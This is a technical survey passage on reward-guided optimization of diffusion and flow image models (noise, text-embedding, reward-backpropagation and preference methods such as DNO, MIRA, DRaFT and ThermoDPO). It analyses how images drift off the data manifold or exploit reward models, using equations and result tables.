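An objective defined in latent space can corrupt pixels even when the diffusion prior itself supplies the gradient. Score distillation uses a frozen diffusion model's denoiser to optimize an image, or a 3D object through its rendered images. *PixSDS* (2026) studies the case where the optimization changes pixels but the denoiser receives only their latent code. The pixels accumulate structured high-frequency noise, even in plain 2D images, while the latent code stays clean. With Stable Diffusion's dimensions, at least 770,048 independent pixel directions leave the latent code unchanged to first order, so the prior cannot correct errors in those directions.

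People were optimizing latents for a learned score before text-to-image diffusion was in common use. Fort and Whitaker recall VQGAN-CLIP, which searched a different type of generator's latent space for images that CLIP matched to a prompt. Its users soon discovered that random augmentations improved and stabilized the results, which again suggests that the decoder alone was not enough. None of this evidence measures how natural an image remains when a developer optimizes a diffusion model's latent code for a preference reward, but the attacks show that passing through the decoder doesn't guarantee a natural image.

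### The starting noise

For the starting noise, J describes the whole sampler. Ben-Hamu and colleagues derive the formula JJᵀg for this case and show what J contains. If an ideal flow sampler takes equal steps of length h, J is a product with one factor per step:

(1 + h·a_t)·I + h·γ_t·Cov(x | z_t).

Here Cov(x | z_t) is the covariance that also determines the denoiser's Jacobian. For the mixture t·x + (1 − t)·ε, a_t is −1/(1 − t) and γ_t is t/(1 − t)³. The a_t term shrinks every direction, and the covariance term restores the directions in which the possible clean images differ. After many steps, J is large in the directions in which real images vary and small in the others. For Gaussian data, JJᵀ is the covariance of the data, so the singular values of J are the data's standard deviations.

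In a two-dimensional example, J has singular value 10 along the manifold and 0.01 perpendicular to it, and the reward gradient is (1, 100), almost entirely off the manifold. Ascent on pixels moves the image in the direction (1, 100). Ascent on the starting noise first multiplies the gradient by Jᵀ, which gives (10, 1). J then maps this change in noise to an image change of (100, 0.01), whose component along the manifold is 10,000 times the perpendicular one. Guidance that uses a Jacobian once, as in the previous section, would give (10, 1).

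The prior slows the search toward unnatural images but does not prevent it. The sampler maps noises to images one to one, so the highest reward over all starting noises equals the highest reward over all images. In the example, if the reward curves equally in both directions, plain gradient ascent closes the gap along the manifold a million times as fast as the gap perpendicular to it. Stopping early therefore gets most of the improvement along the manifold with almost no drift away from it, but the drift still occurs if the optimizer runs long enough.

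The protection also depends on the optimizer. Newton's method rescales each direction by the curvature of the objective. If the sampler is linear, as in the example, a Newton step in the noise moves the image exactly as a Newton step on the pixels would, because the factor JJᵀ cancels. Ben-Hamu and colleagues use L-BFGS, which approximates Newton's method from recent gradients. Over a few iterations, L-BFGS probably undoes only part of the protection, but their theorem describes plain gradient steps, not L-BFGS.

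Ben-Hamu and colleagues' experiment on molecules allows a check that isn't possible with images, because chemistry determines whether each atom has an allowed number of bonds. Their unmodified flow model generated stable molecules 72.2 percent of the time. When they optimized the starting noise for one of six chemical properties, the rate fell to between 56.2 and 60.7 percent. They attribute part of the gap between their method and a stronger competitor to this loss of quality. Most of the molecules were still stable, which is consistent with a prior that limits drift but doesn't prevent it.

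*ReNO* turns early stopping into a practical method. It uses generators with a single denoising step, takes at most 50 gradient steps, and keeps the best-scoring image from the run. The paper states that finding the true optimum is undesirable because it would be an adversarial sample that exploits the reward models. One demonstration rewards a single color channel and penalizes the other two, so the optimum is a solid red or blue image. During optimization, the car in the picture changed color first and the background followed, but the image did not collapse to a solid color.

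*ReNO* also shows how much the choice of reward matters. With the one-step generator SD-Turbo, optimizing CLIPScore alone raised the score for matching colors to objects from 0.551 to 0.663 but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. Optimizing four rewards together raised both scores, to 0.783 and 5.70. In a user study, people preferred the optimized images to SD-Turbo's ordinary ones in 77 percent of comparisons. The images for a given prompt also became more varied. Because the improvement appears in both human preferences and independent measures, it is more than reward hacking, and it shows that a short, restrained search over noise can produce better images.

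### Keeping the noise typical

*Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the optimization is unrestrained. Its method, DNO, optimizes both the starting noise and the fresh noise that the sampler adds at every step. With 50 steps and Stable Diffusion's latent size, the optimizer controls about 836,000 values to produce a latent code of 16,384. Optimizing all of this noise makes the reward rise faster, but it probably also weakens the prior's protection, since few denoising steps remain to correct what the optimizer adds late in sampling.

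In their simplest example of failure, they trained a diffusion model on points in a plane, spread over a ring with radius 0.8 to 1.2, and then rewarded closeness to the point (1.4, 1.4), which is 1.98 from the ring's center. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring. In an image experiment, they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and rewarded average pixel brightness, and after 50 steps the duck was white.

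Tang and colleagues attribute such failures to noise vectors that a Gaussian would almost never produce. The network never trained on such inputs, so its errors on them can be large. The obvious remedy is to penalize atypical noise, but typical noise is hard to define.

*ReNO* and Ben-Hamu and colleagues look only at the length of the noise vector. They add the term

(d − 1)·log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2,

which is highest when the length is about √d. For 16,384 values, that length is 128. In the example above, moving the image one unit off the manifold requires a noise component of 100 along one fixed pattern, where an ordinary component is about 1. An optimizer can add that component and shrink the rest of the vector to a length of 80. The total length is still 128, so the term does not change.

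DNO's penalty is stricter. It splits the noise vector into pairs of values and calculates how improbable their mean and covariance would be for Gaussian noise. A vector of 16,384 values has 8,192 pairs, and the probability that the mean of these pairs has a length above M is at most 2·exp(−2048·M²). At M = 0.1, this bound is about three in a billion. The penalty averages the logarithms of these probabilities over random shuffles of the vector.

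Tang and colleagues tested the penalty on prompts for black animals with a reward for white images, and on prompts for white animals with a reward for black images. At almost the same reward, animals optimized with the penalty were more likely to have the requested color. Stopping an unpenalized run early did not fully reproduce this benefit. When they optimized the aesthetic score, the penalty kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling.

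However, an average over all shuffles depends only on the vector's values, not their order, so it can miss a spatial pattern. Suppose the pattern in the example is a checkerboard, so that each noise value is 0.78 or −0.78 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.62. The values have mean zero and variance one, and shuffling destroys the checkerboard, so the noise passes both of DNO's tests.

A test on the power spectrum would detect this pattern, because white noise has equal expected power at every spatial frequency, while a checkerboard has all its power at one. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adds a penalty based on such a test. Its experiments optimized the aesthetic score on animal prompts, with HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out metrics. Without a penalty, the aesthetic score rose while both held-out scores steadily fell,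 and cartoon-like artifacts appeared. With the new penalty, all three scores were higher at every iteration than with the penalties of *ReNO* or DNO.

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) replaces the penalty with a constraint. At every iteration, it projects both the noise and its gradient onto a set of vectors that resemble white Gaussian noise. In 200 iterations on FLUX, the method raised the chosen reward substantially without a significant loss in held-out rewards. Several of those held-out rewards are barely sensitive to broken structure, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

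### Penalizing the image instead of the noise

A typical noise vector can still produce the wrong picture. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that no restriction on the noise can prevent this, because starting noises that are close together can give very different images.

Their proof uses a toy sampler, x_{t−1} = θ·x_t plus fresh noise of variance σ², with |θ| above 1. If two runs start from z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the distributions of their final outputs after T steps is

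θ^{2T}(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^{2T} − 1)) · (z₁ − z₂)².

After many steps, the factor in front approaches (θ² − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1, it is 1.5 for θ = 2 and 49.5 for θ = 10, and it grows without limit as θ increases. For any one model, the outputs still get closer as the starting noises get closer. The proof shows only that no single bound holds for every model, which is weaker than the proposition sounds. The more direct evidence is a set of Stable Diffusion images that look markedly different after tiny changes to the starting noise.

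The JJᵀ analysis suggests that nearby noises can give different images, but that both images should look natural. In the example with singular values 10 and 0.01, a noise change of 0.1 can move the image by 1 along the manifold but by only 0.001 off it. Limiting how far the noise may move is therefore a reasonable way to prevent off-manifold drift, but it does little to keep the subject from changing.

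MIRA instead penalizes the estimated KL divergence between images generated from the optimized noise and images generated from the original noise. Since nobody can compute that divergence directly, Zhai and colleagues replace it with a quantity that the sampler already provides. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate an image from the original noise, and add up σ_t²·‖s‖² over all the denoising steps, where s is the model's score. Call the total S₀.
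2. Generate an image from the current noise and compute the same total, S.
3. Minimize −r(x) + β·(S₀ − S) with a gradient step on the noise.
4. Repeat from step 2, for 50 iterations in their experiments.

The penalty is not a true distance, because S₀ − S becomes negative whenever the new path has larger scores than the old one, and it then acts as a bonus. Two paths with the same total can also produce entirely different pictures. Zhai and colleagues call the penalty a surrogate and leave its tightness to future work, so the support for MIRA comes from its experiments.

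The comparisons use DNO with its probability penalty switched on. With the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and the aesthetic score as the reward, DNO produced a high-scoring picture that contained no fly, while MIRA's picture scored lower but showed a fly. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded darkness and asked for a white cat, DNO produced an almost black image with no visible cat, while MIRA darkened the scene and kept the cat. When the reward favored small JPEG files, DNO reduced a blue pig and a yellow rabbit to nearly blank images, while a variant of MIRA that needs no reward gradient kept both animals recognizable.

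Zhai and colleagues measured drift with their own surrogate and with CMMD. On the surrogate, DNO's drift grew throughout the optimization while MIRA's stayed near zero, but this comparison is partly circular because MIRA minimizes the surrogate. CMMD is a better check. It compared each method's outputs with 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images of 45 animals, and DNO scored 0.281 and MIRA 0.063, where lower means closer. However, CMMD still relies on CLIP, as does the aesthetic score.

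In the human study, 100 volunteers compared animal images that the two methods had optimized for the aesthetic score. They chose the image they would rather get for the prompt, so the result combines prompt match, beauty and naturalness. MIRA won 80.30 percent of the comparisons, with "neither or both" counting as half. Its advantage was much smaller on the larger model Stable Diffusion XL, where it beat DNO in 55.75 percent of comparisons with HPSv2 as the reward. On the one-step SDXL-Turbo, it beat ReNO in 63.35 percent.

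The tradeoff is that MIRA increases the reward much less. The table shows results on the 45 animal prompts, where GPT-4o judged each method's images against ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Wins over ordinary images | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.37 | – | – | 0.04 |
| Best of 50 samples | 6.11 | 24.07 | 55.6% | 1.6 |
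| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42.2% | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60.0% | 5 |

MIRA achieves less than 8 percent of DNO's gain in aesthetic score, and selecting the best of 50 samples gains more than twice as much as MIRA. MIRA's higher win rate over ordinary images amounts to about two more prompts out of 45. In a direct comparison over five seeds, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to best-of-50 in 62 percent of cases, but it had been instructed to avoid vivid colors, strong sharpening and unnatural lighting, which are typical defects of over-optimized images. When Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA the same running time as DAS, a method that steers several samples at once, MIRA won 38 percent of the comparisons on the aesthetic score.

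The result is different for darkness, where MIRA achieves 84 percent of DNO's gain and best-of-50 only 28 percent. Ordinary samples are rarely very dark, so best-of-50 has few dark images to choose from, but a dark picture of a cat can still look natural. There don't seem to be comparably many natural pictures with an aesthetic score of 9. Searching over noise with an image penalty therefore looks most useful when the desired images are plausible but rare.

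### Which failures leave the manifold

The literature often calls all of these failures out-of-distribution, or simply reward hacking, but they are not all the same kind.

| Reward and request | Result of noise optimization | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score, a fly | Attractive picture without a fly | On-manifold exploitation |
| Brightness, a black duck | White duck | On-manifold exploitation |
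| Darkness, a white cat | Almost completely black image | Off-manifold drift |
| Small JPEG file, a blue pig | Nearly blank image | Off-manifold drift |
| Closeness to a point outside a ring | Every sample leaves the ring | Off-manifold drift |
| Preference scores, various prompts | Oversaturated colors and lost detail | Mostly off-manifold drift |

Tang and colleagues describe the white duck as out-of-distribution because it is improbable given the prompt "black duck", although it is an ordinary picture. They measure the degree of failure by CLIP similarity to the prompt, which can reveal the wrong color but gives little information about broken structure. The picture with the missing fly is also ordinary, so a perfect projection onto the natural-image manifold would leave it unchanged.

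Black and blank images are harder to classify because they have no visible corruption and would probably pass a density check. They still count as drift because the model almost never produces them.

### The text embedding

A developer can also optimize the text embedding instead of the noise, since changing the embedding should change what the picture shows rather than just its static. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, apply this idea to classifier-free guidance, which uses the embedding of an empty text to make its prediction without the prompt. They optimize that embedding and leave the user's prompt unchanged.

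Guidance gives this embedding a strong influence. At a guidance scale of ω, the unprompted prediction is multiplied by 1 − ω in the combined prediction. At a typical scale of 7.5, a change in the unprompted prediction therefore moves the combined one 6.5 times as far in the opposite direction.

At each denoising step, the method adjusts the embedding to raise the reward of the predicted clean image. It penalizes distance from the original embedding and changes in the network's noise prediction, relaxing both penalties as sampling proceeds. It then draws three candidates for the next noisy image and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

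The researchers compared it with DNO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using PickScore as the reward. The other three scores are held out.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| Text embedding | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

The embedding method reached a higher reward and did better on every held-out score. In a blind study with 16 participants, people ranked its images first 42.2 percent of the time, against 30.9 percent for DNO. Some of the advantage comes from choosing among candidates. In a separate test with HPSv2 as the reward, drawing one candidate per step instead of three lowered the held-out ImageReward from 0.74 to 0.59. The two methods also use different penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which variable is optimized.

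Kim and colleagues argue that the embedding space has a semantic structure that keeps the optimizer from exploiting meaningless noise patterns. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a text with 77 × 768 = 59,136 values, more than three times as many as its latent code, so a small number of dimensions cannot explain this protection. Gradient ascent can also reach embeddings that no text would produce, and for those the network's behavior is as uncertain as for atypical noise. And because changing the embedding can easily change a picture's content, the optimizer has a direct way to exploit the reward with on-manifold images. The unchanged prompt and the penalties presumably limit this, and the large rise in ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, suggests that they did for PickScore.

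Kim and colleagues also tested a cruder reward, which favored small JPEG files. The average file shrank from 81.5 to 33.7 kilobytes, but ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89 and the aesthetic score from 5.24 to 4.65. DNO reached 30.1 kilobytes and scored lower on both, at −1.54 and 3.99. The text embedding reduced the damage, but optimizing it could still produce images that people would be unlikely to want.

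## Training the weights on reward gradients or preference pairs

A search over starting noise must be repeated for every image, whereas fine-tuning optimizes the weights once, and each sample then takes the usual time to generate. However, fine-tuning changes the denoiser, and most of the protection described so far came from a frozen one. The frozen denoiser pulled altered images back toward the data and filtered the reward gradient through its Jacobian.

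In the earlier example with data on the horizontal axis of a plane, each denoising step shrank a vertical offset n to 0.9·n. Suppose reward training alters the weights so that every estimate lies 0.5 above the axis. Each step then changes the offset to 0.9·n + 0.1·0.5, so it converges to 0.5 wherever it starts. The sampler pulls as strongly as before, but toward a line that contains no data. Later steps can't correct the offset because they use the same altered weights.

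The factor JJᵀ is also less helpful here than in a search over starting noise, because J describes how the image responds to each weight, and that response need not follow the directions in which real images vary. Using the same weights for every prompt and starting noise probably gives some protection. A pattern of static that raises the reward of one picture may not raise the reward of another, so training favors changes that work on many pictures, such as a texture or a color scheme.

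### Backpropagating the reward through the sampler

The most direct method treats the sampler as one long differentiable function of its weights:

1. Draw a prompt and a starting noise, and generate an image.
2. Score the finished image with the reward model.
3. Backpropagate the score through the decoder and the denoising steps to the weights.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat with new prompts.

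Clark, Vicol and colleagues call this DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues call their version AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023). To save memory, both teams keep the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. This reduces the number of trained values in AlignProp from 800 million to 800,000.

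Backpropagation through 50 sampling steps multiplies 50 Jacobians. If each one stretched the same direction by 10 percent, the product would stretch it 117-fold. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients exploded, and that training worked better when they backpropagated through only the last K steps. Their DRaFT-LV variant backpropagates through only the last step and averages the gradient over several re-noised copies of the image.

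ReFL, which *ImageReward* introduced a few months earlier, also differentiates through a single step. It stops a 40-step sampler at a random point in the last ten steps, estimates the clean image directly from there, and scores that estimate. It stops this late because the reward model could not reliably distinguish good generations from bad ones before about step 30.

The teams disagree about how many steps to differentiate through. The table shows HPSv2 scores after training on HPSv2, with AlignProp's figures rescaled to the same units. The prompts, model versions and training lengths differ, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

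| Steps differentiated | DRaFT | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| Last step | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| All 50 steps | 0.303 | – |
| Random number up to 50 | – | 0.330 |

In *ImageReward*'s experiments, training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results, but in DRaFT's it came close to the best results. No general rule about K follows from these three papers.

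Differentiating only the last step also removes a safeguard. The gradient no longer passes through the Jacobians of earlier denoising steps, so those Jacobians cannot remove its component normal to the manifold. The resulting weight change still affects the whole sampling process, because the same weights run at every noise level. Clark and colleagues trained an adapter through the last few steps, then switched it on only for the end of sampling. It had to run for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to change the images substantially. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched their adapter off during different parts of sampling and found that in early steps it mainly affected what the picture showed, while in late steps it affected fine detail.

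### Early reports of collapse

These methods improved images before they damaged them. In AlignProp's human evaluation, people preferred the tuned model's images to the original Stable Diffusion's in 79 percent of comparisons for quality and 66 percent for prompt match. A DRaFT model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original model followed less than half the time. Training on PickScore also raised HPSv2 scores by 0.018, about 23 percent of the increase from training on HPSv2 directly, so at least that part of the gain does not depend on exploiting HPSv2.

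Clark and colleagues found that longer training made the outputs nearly identical to one another with every gradient method they ran on the aesthetic score. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through all 50 steps, the model generated the same image for every prompt within two epochs. To prevent this, they differentiated through a random number of steps instead, but they still listed over-optimization of imperfect rewards as a limitation.

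Average reward doesn't measure variety, so a model can maximize it by generating the same image every time. Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety by randomly disabling up to 95 percent of the units in the aesthetic scorer, but the outputs still collapsed. Adding a reward for differences between images in the same batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylized.

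Some runs also damaged individual images. Using CLIP's similarity score as the reward raised the score but eventually degraded image quality. Rewarding images that JPEG compresses badly produced strong high-frequency texture and made content less recognizable. One image showed an octopus with more than eight arms. The images drifted off the manifold even though the model ran its own denoiser at every step.

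Researchers used several methods to limit the damage. *ImageReward* alternated reward training with ordinary training on real images and captions to prevent rapid overfitting. Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty and multiplying the finished adapter by a number below one, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. When they trained on HPSv2 and measured PickScore, shrinking the adapter worked best.

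These reports date from 2023 and concern Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but the method and its problems have persisted. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) develops reward backpropagation for newer models and reports gains on three of them. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes a collapse in variety, repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns in diffusion models tuned with reinforcement learning.

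### An image classifier as the reward

Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT to fool ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. They prompted the model for a bear, a dog or a mouse and rewarded it when ResNet-50 labeled the image a cat.

The tuned model gave the animals cat-like textures but left their shapes mostly unchanged. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which relies more on texture than on shape. Because the images fooled the classifier through a visible feature of real cats, this is closer to on-manifold exploitation than to adversarial noise, although combinations such as a bear with a cat's coat don't appear in real photographs.

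The result weakly supports the idea that a diffusion model with shared weights tends to learn visible shortcuts before invisible ones. The evidence is only a few example pictures, and an image with a visible texture could also contain an invisible pattern.

### Reward hacking as an adversarial attack

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward hacking is a form of adversarial attack. A reward model approximates human preference, and they expect the approximation to be worst where a tiny change in the image changes the score a lot. They measure this sharpness as the average over generated images of

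r(x) − min r(x + ε),

where the minimum covers all changes ε shorter than a small radius ρ. In practice, they take one step against the reward gradient g and use r(x) − r(x − ρ·g/‖g‖). For small ρ this is about ρ·‖g‖, so sharpness is essentially the length of the reward gradient.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and recorded the reward's sharpness and two held-out scores during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so held-out scores tended to be lower where the reward was sharper, as they had predicted. But measurements from successive stages of training are not independent, and any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate, so these correlations do not establish that sharpness causes the loss of quality.

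Changing the training gives better evidence. Kim and Sim replace r(x) with a flattened reward, the lowest score within distance ρ of the image, which doesn't require retraining the reward model. Suppose a natural image scores 1.0 with a gradient of length 5, while an exploit scores 1.2 with a gradient of length 50. At ρ = 0.01, the flattened scores are about 0.95 and 0.70, so the natural image now scores higher.

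Their full method, RSA-FT, applies the same idea to the weights of the diffusion model. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate an image and find the small change in the weights that lowers its reward fastest.
2. Generate the image again with the changed weights.
3. Shift that image slightly in the direction that lowers its reward.
4. Compute the reward gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

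The table shows results on the HPSv2 benchmark prompts. HPSv2.1 is an updated version of the training reward, and the other two scores are held out.

| Model and method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
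| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.151 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 31.43 | 22.41 | 1.168 |

RSA-FT raised every score in every pairing here, including the training reward. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from better optimization, since the training reward would more likely have fallen if RSA-FT only limited reward exploitation. The largest gain is over a weak baseline, an AlignProp run that had barely raised HPSv2.1. With ReFL on Stable Diffusion 3, RSA-FT brought PickScore back to about the original model's level.

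Seventeen people also compared images from two backpropagation methods with and without RSA-FT, on Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the RSA-FT images in 57 to 65 percent of comparisons for visual quality and 57 to 68 percent for prompt match. Kim and Sim note that the study is too small for definitive conclusions. The baseline images also came from fine-tuned models, so the study does not show whether the RSA-FT images remained as natural as the original model's.

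Flattening penalizes both the tangent and normal components of the reward gradient, so it should work against any exploit that depends on a steep direction of the reward. But an attractive picture that ignores the prompt can have a high score where the reward is already nearly flat, and flattening would not correct that.

### Training on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model without differentiating a reward. It trains on pairs of images made for the same prompt, a winner and a loser. It raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. DPO comes from the KL-regularized objective whose solution is the reward-tilted distribution, so in theory it only reweights images that the original model can produce.

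Computing an image's probability under a diffusion model is expensive, so practical methods substitute the training error. FlowDPO does this for flow-matching models. For an image x mixed with noise ε, let ℓ be the squared difference between the network's velocity and the correct velocity x − ε, and let Δ be the amount by which ℓ exceeds the frozen model's error on the same input. With subscripts w and l for the winner and loser, the loss is the average of

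log(1 + exp(β·(Δ_w − Δ_l))).

The model can lower this loss by predicting the winner better or the loser worse. As in the KL objective, a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The training signal falls to 1 percent of its maximum once Δ_l exceeds Δ_w by 4.6/β, which is 4.6 at β = 1 and 0.046 at β = 100.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that subtracting the loser's error pushes samples off the manifold. A simple case shows how. At high noise, the same noisy image could have come from the winner w or the loser l, so the network must give one estimate p of the clean image for both. Up to a common factor, the difference between the two errors is

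‖p − w‖² − ‖p − l‖² = −2p·(w − l) + constant.

The squared terms in p cancel, so this difference has no minimum. It keeps falling as p moves past the winner along the straight line from the loser, whereas fitting the winner alone has its minimum at p = w. On a curved manifold, that line soon leaves the manifold. FlowDPO's logarithm shrinks the gradient as the gap between the errors grows, but at β = 1 it does so only once the gap is large.

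### A formal definition of manifold drift

Han and colleagues define the pretrained manifold M₀ as the support of the original model's output distribution, the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. A fine-tuned model exhibits manifold drift if the support of its output distribution is not contained in M₀.

Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for one gradient step on the weights to move an output off a smooth manifold M₀. It assumes that the original model maps a fixed starting noise to a point on M₀. If a step of size α moves this output with a nonzero component normal to M₀, to first order in α, then the new output lies off M₀ for every sufficiently small α.

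The proof relies on the normal part of the movement being proportional to α, whereas a point that moves a distance s along a smooth surface departs from the tangent plane by an amount roughly proportional to s². For example, moving 0.01 along a circle of radius 1, starting at the top, lowers the point by only 0.00005. An update that moves the output 0.01 sideways and 0.001 upward therefore cannot end on the circle. A smaller step does not help, because halving the update halves the upward movement but quarters the drop needed to stay on the circle.

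The theorem holds for any loss, including an ordinary training loss on photographs. In a space with hundreds of thousands of normal directions, almost any change to the weights will have some normal component, so meeting the condition does not separate harmful methods from harmless ones. The theorem also does not bound how far the output moves, and even a departure of a billionth of a brightness level counts as drift.

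The definition also fits real models poorly. A trained flow gives every image some density, so its support is the whole pixel space, and no model can leave it. The definition makes sense for an idealized flow that ends exactly on the data. For real models, it is more useful to ask how much probability moves and how far, which Han and colleagues study experimentally.

### A surface in three dimensions

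Their main test uses a curved sheet with two bumps and a dip between them. They trained a small flow-matching network on points from the sheet, labeled the bumps as preferred and the dip as dispreferred, and fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps. A sample counts as on the manifold if it lies within the sheet's boundaries and no more than 0.15 above or below the surface.

The bottom of the dip is at a height of −0.9, and the top of a bump is 3 units to the side at a height of 1.2. Extending the straight line from the bottom of the dip to the top of the bump by a tenth of its length overshoots to a point 0.31 above the sheet, more than twice the allowed distance.

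Each method then generated 10,000 samples. "Winners only" means ordinary training on points from the bumps, which Han and colleagues call rejection sampling fine-tuning.

| Method | In a preferred region | On the manifold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
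| FlowDPO, β = 1, with KL-style penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with winner training | 91.7% | 88.5% | 82.9% |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

With β = 1, FlowDPO put 92 percent of its samples above or below the preferred regions and none on the sheet. A developer who checked only whether samples met the preference would have called this run a success. Raising β to 100 kept the samples on the sheet but had little effect on the preference, since the preferred regions already cover 40 percent of the sheet's length. The KL-style penalty, which limits how far the network's velocity moves from the original's, had a similar effect.

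Training on only the preferred samples did nearly as well as the best method, which is unsurprising because those samples came from the true manifold. With ten times as many steps, it placed 97.5 percent of its outputs in the preferred regions and 96.5 percent on the manifold, better than any ThermoDPO result after 10,000 steps.

The complete departure occurred only on this surface. When Han and colleagues repeated the test on four other shapes, FlowDPO with β = 1 kept 28 percent of samples on a cylinder, 39 percent on a sphere, 59 percent on a plane and 63 percent on a saddle. The plane result is puzzling because a straight line between two points on a plane stays on the plane. Some samples may have landed beyond its edge, and errors in the network could also have contributed.

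### Anchoring the winner

ThermoDPO, the method that Han and colleagues propose, adds the winner's own error to the loss. With t = 0 for pure noise and t = 1 for the clean image, the version used in their main experiments averages

τ·log(1 + exp((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + exp(t²·ℓ_w/τ)),

where the temperature τ is (1 − t)/β. When τ is small, this is close to the largest of three numbers: 0, Δ_w − Δ_l and t²·ℓ_w.

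Suppose that at t = 0.8 the winner's error is 0.5, the same as under the original model, and the loser's error has risen by 0.2. The three numbers are 0, −0.2 and 0.32, so the loss is about 0.32. Raising the loser's error further no longer lowers the loss, and only a better prediction of the winner does, which removes the incentive to overshoot. Near t = 0 the third number is almost zero, and the comparison between winner and loser can still influence the overall composition.

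Han and colleagues also prove a bound on drift. If the network reconstructs a noised winner in one step, the squared distance from the result to the data manifold is at most ((1 − t)/t)² times the loss. This is because the winner lies on the manifold, so the reconstruction is at least as close to the manifold as to the winner. The bound comes entirely from the winner's error, so training on winners alone has a similar guarantee. The bound applies to reconstructions of noised training images, not to new samples generated from pure noise.

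### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5

For real images, Han and colleagues used text accuracy as the reward. They generated 64 images for each of 1,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ranked them using optical character recognition (OCR), and kept one winner and one loser per prompt. They then measured text accuracy again, along with GenEval and two held-out preference scores, HPSv3 and UniReward. The table gives results at a guidance scale of 4.5, with β = 100 for the methods that use it.

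| Method | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with KL-style penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| FlowDPO with winner training | 0.88 | 0.64 | 8.85 | 3.10 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

FlowDPO improved text accuracy but lowered all three held-out scores, while ThermoDPO improved all four. ThermoDPO's average improvement of 16.0 percent is the highest in the comparison, but that average includes text accuracy, the score used for training. On the three held-out scores alone, ThermoDPO gained 5.5 percent on average, compared with 9.0 percent for training on winners, though it improved text accuracy much more.

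The KL variant had the best text accuracy, and its held-out scores stayed close to the original model's. Yet Han and colleagues report noticeable damage in its example images, as well as in those from FlowDPO with and without winner training, so the held-out scores evidently did not reflect much of the damage. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise reports that a KL penalty mainly delays reward hacking, which looks similar with or without the penalty at the same reward level.

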